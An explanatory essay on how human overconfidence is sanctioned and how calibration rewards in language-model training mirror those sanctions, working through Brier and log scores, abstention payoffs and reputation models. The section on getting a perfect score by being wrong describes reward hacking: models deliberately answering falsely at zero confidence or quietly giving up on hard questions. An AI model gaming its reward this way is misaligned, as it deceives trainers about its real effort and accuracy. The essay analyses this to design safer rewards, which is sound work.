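# Social Sanctions on Human Overconfidence and Their Counterparts in Model Training

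## What overconfidence is, and what it takes to punish it

Overconfidence means being surer of a claim, or of one's own ability, than one's accuracy warrants. When people are confidently wrong, listeners may stop believing them, a court may hold them liable, reviewers may send their work back, and a public record of their predictions may embarrass them. These are sanctions, which are penalties that other people impose on a speaker for breaking a norm, in this case the norm against unwarranted confidence. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also make confident errors, which are false statements expressed with high confidence. Their developers train them with numerical rewards, and some of those rewards penalise confident errors in a way that resembles the human sanctions. How close the resemblance is depends first on what overconfidence is, and then on what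 the sanctions do to people and how a reward works.

Sam Wang, a neuroscientist, co-founded the Princeton Election Consortium, a site that forecasts American elections from polls. On election day in 2016, Quanta Magazine (2016) reported that he put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at over 99%, while his rival Nate Silver had her in the low 70s. (Wang later gave his final figure as 93%.) He had also promised to eat a bug if Donald Trump won more than 240 electoral votes. Trump won the presidency, and King, in *Poll Expert Eats Bug After Being Wrong About Trump*, describes Wang eating crickets in honey on CNN. Wang's own account of his program is better evidence of overconfidence than the miss, since things with a 7% chance do happen. Polls can all err in the same direction, and he had allowed for a shared error of less than one percentage point, but the actual error was about two. If he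 had allowed for two points, the program would have given Clinton a 68% chance.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Three chatbots also gave three different titles for his doctoral dissertation, all wrong. Later models have the same fault. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, caught ChatGPT attributing a video of a fire in Glasgow to an Israeli news outlet and giving a posting date and a street in Tel Aviv. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) says that inventions may be getting rarer, but that the wrong answers are just as polished. A reader cannot tell from the reply "15-06" that the date is a guess.

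### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists had long used "overconfidence" for three different errors, which Moore and Healy distinguished in a 2008 article, *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when she thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. The ranges contain the answer less than half the time. Wang's error was overprecision, because he set the margin around his polls too narrow.

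The three do not rise and fall together. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores and yet believe they did worse than others; on easy tasks both errors reverse. Moore and Healy can explain this without any appeal to vanity. A quiz-taker begins with an expectation, comes out with a gut feeling about how she did, and settles somewhere between the two:

expected score = α × prior expectation + (1 − α) × gut feeling

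The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the gut feeling is less reliable. She has even less information about other people, so her estimate of their scores stays closer to her initial expectation. Suppose she expected a 5, but the quiz was very hard and everybody scored 1. If she moves three quarters of the way from 5 to 1 for herself and half of the way for the others, she guesses 2 for herself and 3 for them. She has overestimated her score but underestimated her rank, so a sanction on boasting about rank would not apply to her. Overprecision is the most persistent of the three forms of overconfidence, and rarely reverses.

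Researchers have tried to measure all three in language models, with unequal success. Overestimation is fairly straightforward to measure. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They switched off step-by-step reasoning because a model that reasons first can solve the task before it predicts. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved.

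Overprecision is also easy to measure, and the results are worse. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and labour statistics, requesting ranges with a 95% chance of containing the true value. Between 9% and 44% of the ranges contained it, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, but extra reasoning did not consistently help. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used rough-estimation puzzles and found that ranges meant to contain the answer 99% of the time did so 65% of the time. Both teams could correct most of the error afterwards by using a statistical method to widen the ranges, so the error is at least regular.

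Overplacement is the doubtful case, because it is not obvious who a model's peers are. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, had models answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. Stated confidence rose for the expert and fell for the layman while accuracy hardly changed, which looks more like a stereotype about people than a judgement about the model's own rank. Debates give a cleaner comparison. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, set ten models against one another and asked each privately for its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% at the start to 83.3% by the last round, although the two sides' chances cannot add up to more than 100%. Some models were presumably better debaters than others, but the bias persisted when each faced an identical copy of itself, with the average rising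 from 64.1% to 75.2%. These models date from early 2025, and none of the studies in this group covers systems released in late 2026.

The most common way to measure overconfidence is to ask for a confidence figure after each question. This cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure that an answer is right is the same as overestimating one's chance of getting that question right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own test of eleven models. To separate the two, a test would have to ask the model to estimate its total score and then ask how certain it is of that estimate. For example, a student who is certain she failed an exam that she passed has underestimated her score but is too sure of her estimate.

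### Calibration, and why it is not accuracy

When a person states her confidence as a number, we can test her calibration. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a person as calibrated if, over the long run, the statements to which she gives a certain probability turn out true in that proportion. For example, 80% of the claims she makes with 80% confidence should be true. She is overconfident if only 70% are true, and underconfident if 95% are. To check, we can group her claims by stated confidence and count the true ones in each group. The table does this for four imaginary speakers who make twenty claims each.

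| Speaker | Stated confidence | Claims | True | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| A | 60% | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 100% | 20 | 15 | +25 points |
| C | 50% | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 7 | +20 points |
| D | 50% | 10 | 7 | −20 points |

A and B each make fifteen true claims out of twenty, but only A is calibrated. C is perfectly calibrated but right only half the time, which takes no knowledge on yes-or-no questions, so good judgement must require more than calibration. A can also tell her safe claims from her shaky ones. *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) calls this ability discrimination. In its comparison of students in China and the United States, the Americans were better calibrated, the Chinese discriminated better, and the two groups did about equally well overall.

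D shows why researchers use more than one measure. The simplest is average confidence minus accuracy, which is 25 points for B and zero for D, whose errors cancel out. Expected calibration error takes the gap in each group of claims, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps according to the number of claims:

expected calibration error = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |accuracy in group − confidence in group|

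That gives 25 points for B and 20 for D, but the measure cannot distinguish an overconfident speaker from an underconfident one.

In a 1977 experiment cited by Yates and colleagues, people answering general-knowledge questions were 72.4% certain on average and 63.8% correct. Michael and colleagues' models were 88% certain and 79% correct. Both gaps are about nine points, but we shouldn't read much into that, because the size of the gap depends on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues also asked models to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess was close. For a guess within one year, the models gave a probability of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For a guess within twenty years, they gave 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. A single figure for a model's overconfidence therefore depends on the choice of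 questions as well as the model.

A perfectly calibrated speaker can also look overconfident through bad luck. Someone who makes ten claims with 90% confidence will get three or more of them wrong about 7% of the time. Anyone who punishes single errors will punish some people who were exactly as sure as they should have been.

### Four human sanctions and a checklist

Reputation is what listeners believe about a speaker's reliability. Overconfidence damages it when listeners remember the speaker's errors and discount the next claim. Overconfidence can also improve it, because of the confidence heuristic, the habit of assuming that confident speakers are competent.

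Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. A surveyor who carelessly certifies an unsound house may have to compensate the buyer. Overconfidence is not itself a legal wrong, and a claimant normally has to show damage and fault.

In peer review, other specialists read a manuscript before a journal publishes it and may ask for weaker wording or recommend rejection. The writer often faces this penalty before anyone knows whether the claim is true.

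A prediction track record lists dated forecasts with their outcomes. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, attributes American weather forecasters' good calibration to feedback that arrives within hours. Feedback gives forecasters information, but a track record becomes a sanction only when other people read it and act on it.

For any of these to restrain overconfidence, four things seem necessary:

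1. a claim definite enough to be wrong;
2. an outcome that becomes known;
3. a way to trace the claim to its speaker;
4. a cost that changes later behaviour.

This is a working checklist for comparing people with models. It does not come from the psychological or legal literature, and the evidence may show that it is incomplete or too strict. Peer review already fits the second item poorly, because reviewers use their own judgement instead of an outcome.

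Wang's forecast clearly meets the first three conditions, since it gave a percentage and a number of electoral votes, the result came within days, and his name was on the site. Whether it meets the fourth is less clear. He doubled the allowance for polling error, but nobody can say whether he did so because of the crickets or because he had seen his mistake. Even after the change, Scientific American reported, his 2020 predictions were optimistic again, with 342 electoral votes for Joe Biden, who won 306.

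The invented birthday also meets the first three items, but it meets the second only because the researchers knew the answer. An ordinary user might never have found out that the date was wrong. A speaker can also escape the first item by hedging. Michael and colleagues threw out 54 responses in which models had said things like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", for which they had set no scoring rule. The birthday fails the fourth item outright. The wrong dates changed nothing in DeepSeek-V3 because of how developers make such a model.

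### How a language model is made, and what a reward does

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters so that the words that actually came next become more probable. The developer is trying to reduce the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

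So pretraining already penalizes confident error, and the penalty is proper in the technical sense that honest probabilities earn the best expected score. But it applies to predicting words in the training text. Suppose that a model has no information about Kalai's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over the year. The probability of 1 in 365 that it gives each date is perfectly calibrated. To answer, however, the model has to pick a date, and the reader sees the date without the probability. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that a well-calibrated pretrained model will make errors even if its training text contains none. Their rule of thumb for facts without a pattern is that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This does not prove that every finished model must invent things, because a model can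 also decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes that point, but concedes that the later stages of training do not fully remove the errors.

Those later stages use rewards. In preference training, human raters compare answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which answers they prefer. This second model scores the language model's output. If raters share the confidence heuristic, a confident tone will earn a higher score, and Michael and colleagues suspect that this happens. In training on checkable answers, the developer uses problems such as sums or programs that must pass tests, and rewards the model according to whether the final answer is right.

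A reward is a number that the training program attaches to an answer. Often, the model produces several answers to the same question, and the program compares each one's reward with the average. It then shifts the parameters to make answers above the average more probable and answers below it less probable, in proportion to the difference. Suppose four attempts at a hard question produce one right answer, two wrong answers and one "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the average is 0.25. The right answer is 0.75 above the average, while the two wrong answers and the "I don't know" are each 0.25 below it, so training discourages those three equally. Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, makes this complaint about training after the first stage in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extend it to the public tests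 developers use to compare models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

If a wrong answer now loses a point, the average falls to −0.25, with wrong answers 0.75 below it and "I don't know" 0.25 above. The same arithmetic now makes abstention, or declining to answer, more frequent. The model need not want the points or mind losing them. In the terms of the checklist, the deduction is a cost only because it changes later behaviour. It also works only on what the model produces, so it cannot reinforce "I don't know" if that answer never appears among the attempts.

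Once training ends, a model's parameters normally stay fixed until the developer trains it again, so a confident error in conversation does not change them. The model can learn from the error only through the text it is given. Barkan and colleagues tested this kind of learning by offering models nine programming jobs in a row. A model gained a dollar for each success, lost a dollar for each failure, and had even odds of being able to do each job. The earlier jobs and their results stayed in view. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the jobs, which is the right number, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Even the models that became more selective still put their chance of success above one half, although the text they were given showed that they had failed half the time.

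## Theory: scoring rules and payoffs for declining to answer

One way to discourage confident error is to ask for a probability and score it against the outcome. Another, which doesn't require a probability, is to deduct points for wrong answers and let the speaker decline to answer. The first method comes from weather forecasting, and the second from pattern recognition and school exams. The two methods are nearly equivalent, and the mathematics is the same whether the points go to a person or to a model in training.

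### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the Brier score in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability that a claim is true and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, so a reward based on the score must use its negative. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, calls it by far the most widely used measure of how well forecasts match events.

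Suppose a claim has a true chance p of being right, and the speaker reports a confidence of c. With probability p she earns −(1 − c)², and otherwise she earns −c². On average she gets

expected reward = −p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

which rearranges to −(c − p)² − p(1 − p). Her report has no effect on the second term. The first term is zero when c = p and negative everywhere else, so she does best by reporting exactly what she believes. If p is 0.6, reporting 0.6 earns −0.24 and reporting 0.95 earns −0.3625. The difference of 0.1225 is the square of her exaggeration, 0.35. Small exaggerations are therefore very cheap. Reporting 0.65 would cost her only 0.0025.

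A rule can punish confident errors more than hesitant ones and still reward overconfidence. Suppose the reward is c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 95% then loses more than a wrong answer at 60%. If the answerer's actual confidence is p, the expected reward is c(2p − 1), which rises with c whenever p is above 0.5. At p = 0.6, an honest report earns 0.12 on average and a claim of complete certainty earns 0.20. Removing the square from the Brier score, so that the penalty is the distance between report and outcome, creates the same incentive to exaggerate.

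*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if no other report has a better expected score than honest probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the linear rule is not proper. A rule that gives one point for every right answer is only weakly proper, because the stated confidence doesn't affect the score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits McCarthy with the first general description of proper rules, in 1956, and reports that they became a standard way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s.

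### The log score and the price of certainty

For an answer stated with confidence c, the log score gives a reward of ln c if the answer is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. It is the pretraining loss with the sign reversed, applied to a whole claim instead of the next word. Gneiting credits it to Good (1952). It is also strictly proper because, if the answer has probability p of being right, the slope of the expected reward, p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), is zero only at c = p. The two scores differ in how they treat a speaker who is nearly certain and wrong.

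| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 90% | −0.81 | −2.30 |
| 99% | −0.98 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | −1.00 | −6.91 |
| 100% | −1 | minus infinity |

Under the Brier score, a speaker who raises her confidence from 99% to 100% adds only 0.02 to her penalty if she is wrong. The log score gives an infinite penalty for a single error at 100%, which no number of later correct answers can offset. This may discourage people from claiming certainty, but it also means that one mistake by the person marking the answers could outweigh thousands of correct marks. Designers who use the log score in training therefore tend to keep confidence slightly above 0 and below 1.

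### What goes into a Brier score

A good Brier score takes more than calibration. Yates sets out a formula, due to Murphy, that splits the average score into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − discrimination

Outcome variance is the share of claims that come true multiplied by the share that do not. Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each stated level. Discrimination measures how far accuracy differs between the levels. For the four imaginary speakers of the previous section, the formula gives these figures:

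| Speaker | Brier score | Outcome variance | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right 90% of the time at 90%, and 60% at 60% | 0.165 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| B: always certain, right 75% of the time | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| C: always at 50%, right half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| D: right 70% of the time, whether at 90% or 50% | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 |

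B, C and D tie. B knows more than C, but loses the whole advantage by overstating it.

Yates treats outcome variance as beyond a forecaster's control, like whether it rains. It can make raw scores a misleading basis for praise or blame. He imagines two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23. The first looks much better, but only 10% of her patients had the disease, against 45% of her colleague's. Subtracting the outcome variance leaves +0.04 for her and −0.0175 for him. He did slightly better than someone who quoted the overall rate for every patient, and she did worse.

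### Paying for silence, or charging for errors

Most claims come without a number attached, so the other method scores only what the speaker does. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and an error costs L points. Answering is then worth p − (1 − p)L on average. This is better than nothing when

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, which I will write as t.

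| Cost of an error (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Average payoff from answering at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

A speaker with an 80% chance of being right should answer if a wrong answer loses 3 points, but decline if it loses 9. With no penalty for errors, as in ordinary accuracy scoring, even a wild guess has a better expected score than declining. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, a designer can set the penalty at L = t/(1 − t), which is 99 points for a threshold of 99%.

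Rewarding abstention creates the same incentives as penalising errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and an error earns 0. Subtracting t from all three payoffs and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which are the payoffs of the penalty version. These steps don't change which choice is best, so deducting 3 points for an error is equivalent to giving 75% credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prefer the credit version because test-takers can read the threshold directly from it. The two versions are less interchangeable in training, where the size of a reward can affect how much the parameters change. At a threshold of 90%, the differences between payoffs are ten times as large in the penalty version.

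The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may refuse to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) summarises the rule: refuse when the expected penalty for answering is greater than the penalty for refusing. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.25 for a refusal, the system should refuse whenever its chance of error is above 25%, which is the same as requiring a 75% chance of being correct before it answers, the threshold given earlier.

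Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers use the same arithmetic, usually with a much lower threshold. Suppose a question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a mark. The threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20%, which is the chance of guessing correctly at random. A student who can rule out one option has a 25% chance and should guess. The deduction removes the expected gain from blind guessing, but she can still gain by answering when she is unsure. To set a threshold of 75%, the examiner would have to deduct three marks for each wrong answer.

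### Getting a perfect score by being wrong

A model that answers questions chooses the claim on which it is scored, unlike a weather forecaster, who cannot affect whether it rains. This creates a loophole in the Brier score. A model can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of zero, and earn the maximum reward of 0. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, earns −0.24 on average. In Murphy's formula, making every answer false removes the outcome variance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, saw this happen when they trained a model on the Brier score alone.

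The obvious remedy is to add a point for being right:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − k × Brier score

Here k is the weight on calibration. The model still does best by reporting its honest confidence, because the extra point does not depend on c. An honest report earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. A deliberate error at zero confidence still earns 0, so the remedy works only if an honest attempt never averages less than 0. The table compares two values of k and adds the log score with a point for correctness.

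| Chance of being right | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Log score plus 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.125 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.375 | 0.19 |

At k = 1, the best attainable expected reward is p², so a better chance of being right always raises it. At k = 2, a deliberate error earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any question the model has less than an even chance of getting right. The limit is k = 1 because, near p = 0, a small increase in p raises the expected correctness reward by the same amount but increases the expected Brier penalty by about k times that amount, since it is harder to assign an accurate confidence to an unlikely answer than to an impossible one. If k is above 1, the penalty grows faster than the reward.

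With the log score, a model that is 60% likely to be right would still do better to get the question wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that a correctness reward prevents this only if, at every confidence p, it is at least as large as the penalty for being right minus the penalty for being wrong. That difference never exceeds 1 for the Brier score, but for the log score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed reward is large enough unless the designer also limits the range of p.

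This kind of reward hacking could be hard to spot. At k = 2 the reward gives the model no incentive to fail on easy questions, so its overall accuracy might even rise during training while it gives up on hard ones. If the grader marks "I don't know" as wrong, that reply at zero confidence also earns 0, so the reward does not favour it over a deliberate falsehood, even though a designer might be quite happy with it.

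### The general conditions

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards are safe from this loophole. They let a right answer at confidence c earn f(c) and a wrong one earn g(c), where both are smooth functions. A reward passes if honest confidence is always a best report and if a better chance of being right never lowers the best attainable reward. They prove that it passes exactly when three conditions hold:

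1. f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal at every confidence between 0 and 1. Call their common value h(c).
2. h(c) is never positive.
3. As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

The first condition follows from requiring honesty. The expected reward, pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c), can peak at c = p only if its slope there is zero, so pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p) = 0. The second condition makes this point a peak and not a trough. It also means that confidence raises the reward for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. Shuford, Albert and Massengill had proved a version of this in 1966.

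The third condition removes the motive for deliberate errors. The best attainable reward rises with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p). Since f never falls and g never rises, this gap is smallest at zero confidence, so a designer only needs to check it there. For the Brier reward with a correctness point, f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is 0, so k can be at most 1. The log score fails the condition because f(0) is minus infinity.

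If h is negative everywhere, honesty and effort are strictly better than the alternatives. The plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has h = 0 everywhere, so it meets the condition only weakly. It gives a model no reason to fail on purpose, but also no reason to state its confidence honestly.

### How the two methods meet

A confidence score and an abstention payoff look like different sanctions. To see the connection, imagine that a model states an answer with confidence c to a crowd of users, each with a threshold t. A user accepts the answer if c is at least t and otherwise ignores it. The model earns 1 for each user who accepts a right answer, loses t/(1 − t) for each who accepts a wrong one, and gets nothing from the rest. Now give each user a weight of 2(1 − t), so that tolerant users count for more than strict ones, and add up the payoffs over all thresholds from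 0 to c:

if right: ∫ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

if wrong: −∫ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫ 2t dt = −c²

These are exactly the payoffs of the correctness-plus-Brier reward at k = 1. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result by rescaling the payoffs to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for an error. It then takes an unweighted average over thresholds, because the rescaling has the same effect as the weights.

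The crowd of users also explains the size of the penalty for exaggeration. If p is 0.6 and the model reports 0.95, users with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.95 act on its answer when they would have been better off ignoring it. Each of them contributes an expected 2(p − t), which is negative, and these contributions total −0.1225, the same loss as in the first example.

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson et al., 2026) assumes a different mix of users. It weights all thresholds equally, so strict users, who lose far more from an error, count as much as tolerant ones. The resulting score is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. With p = 0.6, overstating confidence by 0.35 lowers the expected score by 0.48, while understating it by the same amount lowers it by 0.10. The expected Brier reward falls by 0.12 either way. A designer who thinks overconfidence is worse than underconfidence can therefore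 penalize it more heavily and still keep honesty the best policy.

Tan and colleagues show that every reward that meets their conditions is a weighted sum of abstention payoffs, plus a fixed amount that is at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones. For the Brier reward, the fixed amount for a right answer is 1 − k. At k = 2 it is −1, so the reward includes a penalty for answering correctly.

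### What the theory takes for granted

All of this assumes that somebody finds out whether the answer was right. If the grader makes mistakes, the confidence report that earns the highest expected score can differ from the model's actual chance of being right. Suppose the grader marks 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right. A model with a 95% chance of being right then has an 86% chance of being marked right, so reporting 86% earns the highest expected score. Tan and colleagues list noisy grading as a limitation of their work, along with the assumption that every answer is either wholly right or wholly wrong.

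The threshold formula also needs a value for L, and the harm from an error depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, placing a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Any positive L fits that ranking, so the ranking is compatible with a threshold of 1% or 99%.

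Finally, the theory assumes a speaker who maximises her expected score and knows her own chance of being right. People may not maximise expected score. An exam candidate who minds losing a mark twice as much as she enjoys gaining one will behave as if L were 2 when it is 1, and answer only when her chance of being right is at least 67%, instead of 50%. Speakers may also misjudge their chance of being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper from 2000, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. If a model estimates a 95% chance of being right when the true chance is 70%, it will answer even when an error loses 9 points, and will lose 2 points on average.

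Training can in principle correct that by making such answers less frequent, but telling a trained model the penalty may not be enough. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models the penalty for errors and let them abstain. On two sets of very hard questions, their average payoff fell well below zero as the penalty rose, although they could have earned zero by declining every question.

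## Theory: reputation, liability and who can be punished

A scoring rule works only if somebody keeps score, and outside exams and forecasting contests, usually nobody does. The risk of losing clients or being sued is what restrains an overconfident surveyor or stock-picker. Economists have worked out when these threats succeed, when they fail, and when they make advice worse. They assume a speaker who has something to lose and can foresee the loss. It is far from clear that a language model is such a speaker, and some philosophers conclude that it therefore cannot assert anything.

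### Why an adviser holds back

Imagine an adviser whose tip has a 60% chance of being right. If she tells the client so, he pays her 1. If she claims to be certain, he pays her 3. He forgives a failed tip that she called doubtful, but if he catches her in a confident error he never comes back. She has ten more dates on which she could advise him honestly for a fee of 1, and each date's fee is worth only 95% as much to her as the fee of the date before. This percentage is her discount factor, δ. In today's terms, her later fees are worth

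δ + δ² + … + δ¹⁰ = δ(1 − δ¹⁰)/(1 − δ) ≈ 7.62

Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, uses the same figure to illustrate how heavily future work can weigh with a patient expert. Overselling earns the adviser an extra 2 today, but it carries a 40% chance of losing 7.62, which is an average loss of 3.05. She does better by being honest. In general, she holds back if

gain today < chance of error × chance that the client notices × value of later fees

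| Situation | Value of later fees | Average loss from overselling | Gain today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten later dates, client notices every error | 7.62 | 3.05 | 2 |
| Three later dates, client notices every error | 2.71 | 1.08 | 2 |
| Ten later dates, client notices half the errors | 7.62 | 1.52 | 2 |
| Ten later dates, every error noticed, δ = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2 |

Honesty is the better choice for her only in the first row. For honesty to be better, she needs at least six later dates if the client notices every error. If she has ten, he must notice about two errors in three.

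If an adviser and her client both know when their relationship will end, she has nothing left to lose on the last date, so she will oversell and the client will ignore her. Her reputation is then worthless on the last date, so she has no reason to protect it on the date before, and the same reasoning runs back to the beginning. Honesty can survive if nobody knows when the relationship will end. It can also survive if the client is unsure of the adviser's motives, as Sobel (1985) shows in *A Theory of Credibility*. As *Honestly Dishonest* summarises his game, the adviser is either a "friend", who wants what the client wants, or an "enemy", who wants the opposite. Even an enemy may tell the truth for a while in order to look like a friend. Sobel also works out when an enemy does better to deceive the client and lose that reputation.

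Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, study a game in which investors can credibly punish their adviser. Five investors each have 7 tokens, which they can keep or put into a project. Anyone who invests receives the number of investors plus the quality of the project, which runs from 0 to 5. If all five invest, they lose at a quality of 0 or 1, break even at 2, and gain above that. The adviser gets imperfect information about the quality. She earns 10 if everybody invests and 2 otherwise, except that at a quality of 0 she earns 10 only if everybody stays out.

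If they play once, she can recommend every project that she reads as better than 0. The investors should still follow her even though she oversells, because they average 7.73 tokens by doing so, against 7 if they keep their money. Over twenty rounds, they can hold her to a higher standard by threatening to stop investing for good if she recommends a project that only she could gain from. They have no reason to relent afterward, since nobody profits by investing alone. This threat can restrain her until the last few rounds, and the advisers in the laboratory did show restraint.

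### When reputation makes advice worse

In the first example, the client could tell an honest 60% from a boast. But often an audience sees only a forecast and an outcome, and uses them to guess the forecaster's ability. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyse an expert who wants only to look well informed.

Suppose an economist has private evidence about whether a recession is coming. Half of all economists are good, with evidence that is right 80% of the time, and the other half have evidence that is right 60% of the time. She doesn't know which group she is in, so she gives her evidence a 70% chance of being right. The public puts the chance of a recession at 80%, but her evidence points against one, so she puts it at 63%. If the public takes forecasts at face value, a correct forecast raises its estimate of her chance of being good from 50% to 57%, and a wrong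 one lowers it to 33%. On average, that estimate would be 42% if she reported her evidence honestly by predicting no recession, and 48% if she predicted a recession. She therefore predicts a recession, as she would have if her evidence had pointed to one, so the public learns nothing from her forecast.

In this case, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that she will be honest only if the public's starting probability lies between 30% and 70%. Outside that range, her evidence cannot change which outcome is more likely. Her reputation then works like the plain accuracy score in the previous section, which rewards giving the likelier answer, regardless of confidence.

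The same arithmetic produces herding. Suppose the public initially puts the chance of a recession at 55%. The first economist has evidence of a recession and says so, which raises the public's estimate to 74%. The second has evidence against a recession, which cancels the first economist's evidence and brings her own estimate back to 55%. Predicting a recession is therefore still better for her reputation, so she predicts one too. The public hears two experts agree, although their evidence conflicts. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) had described managers who copy one another's investments and ignore what they know because they worry about their standing in the labour market. It attributed this mainly to a similarity in the information that good managers receive. The two economists here have independent evidence, and Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, under very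 general conditions, experts do not report honestly even without any such similarity.

They prove that when evidence varies in strength, an expert who does not know her own ability can be fully honest only in specially balanced cases. In their main examples, she shades her report towards what the audience already expects, because an extreme forecast looks like the product of bad data, and this would make her sound too moderate. The bias can reverse if she knows how able she is and the audience expects her overall opinion instead of her raw evidence. Able experts hold more extreme opinions, so she exaggerates to sound like one, and her concern for reputation then causes overconfidence instead of curbing it.

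An expert can also protect herself by being vague. In Davies's theory, a doctor can say "take the drug", which is right half the time, or she can name a symptom and say "take it only if you have this". With figures from his paper, the more specific advice is right 90% of the time if she is competent and 50% if she is not. She has a 25% chance of being competent, so the specific advice is right 60% of the time on average. But the result also changes the patient's estimate of her competence, which rises to 37.5% if the advice is right and falls to 6.25% if it is wrong. Davies assumes that the value of her reputation grows with the square root of that estimate, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. She then gives the specific advice only if a perfect reputation is worth less than 3.07 times as much to her as one correct treatment. With ten later appointments, it could easily be worth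 more. The prospect of future work, which kept the first adviser honest, therefore makes this one vague. Her vague claim does not meet the first condition on the checklist, that a claim must be definite enough to be wrong.

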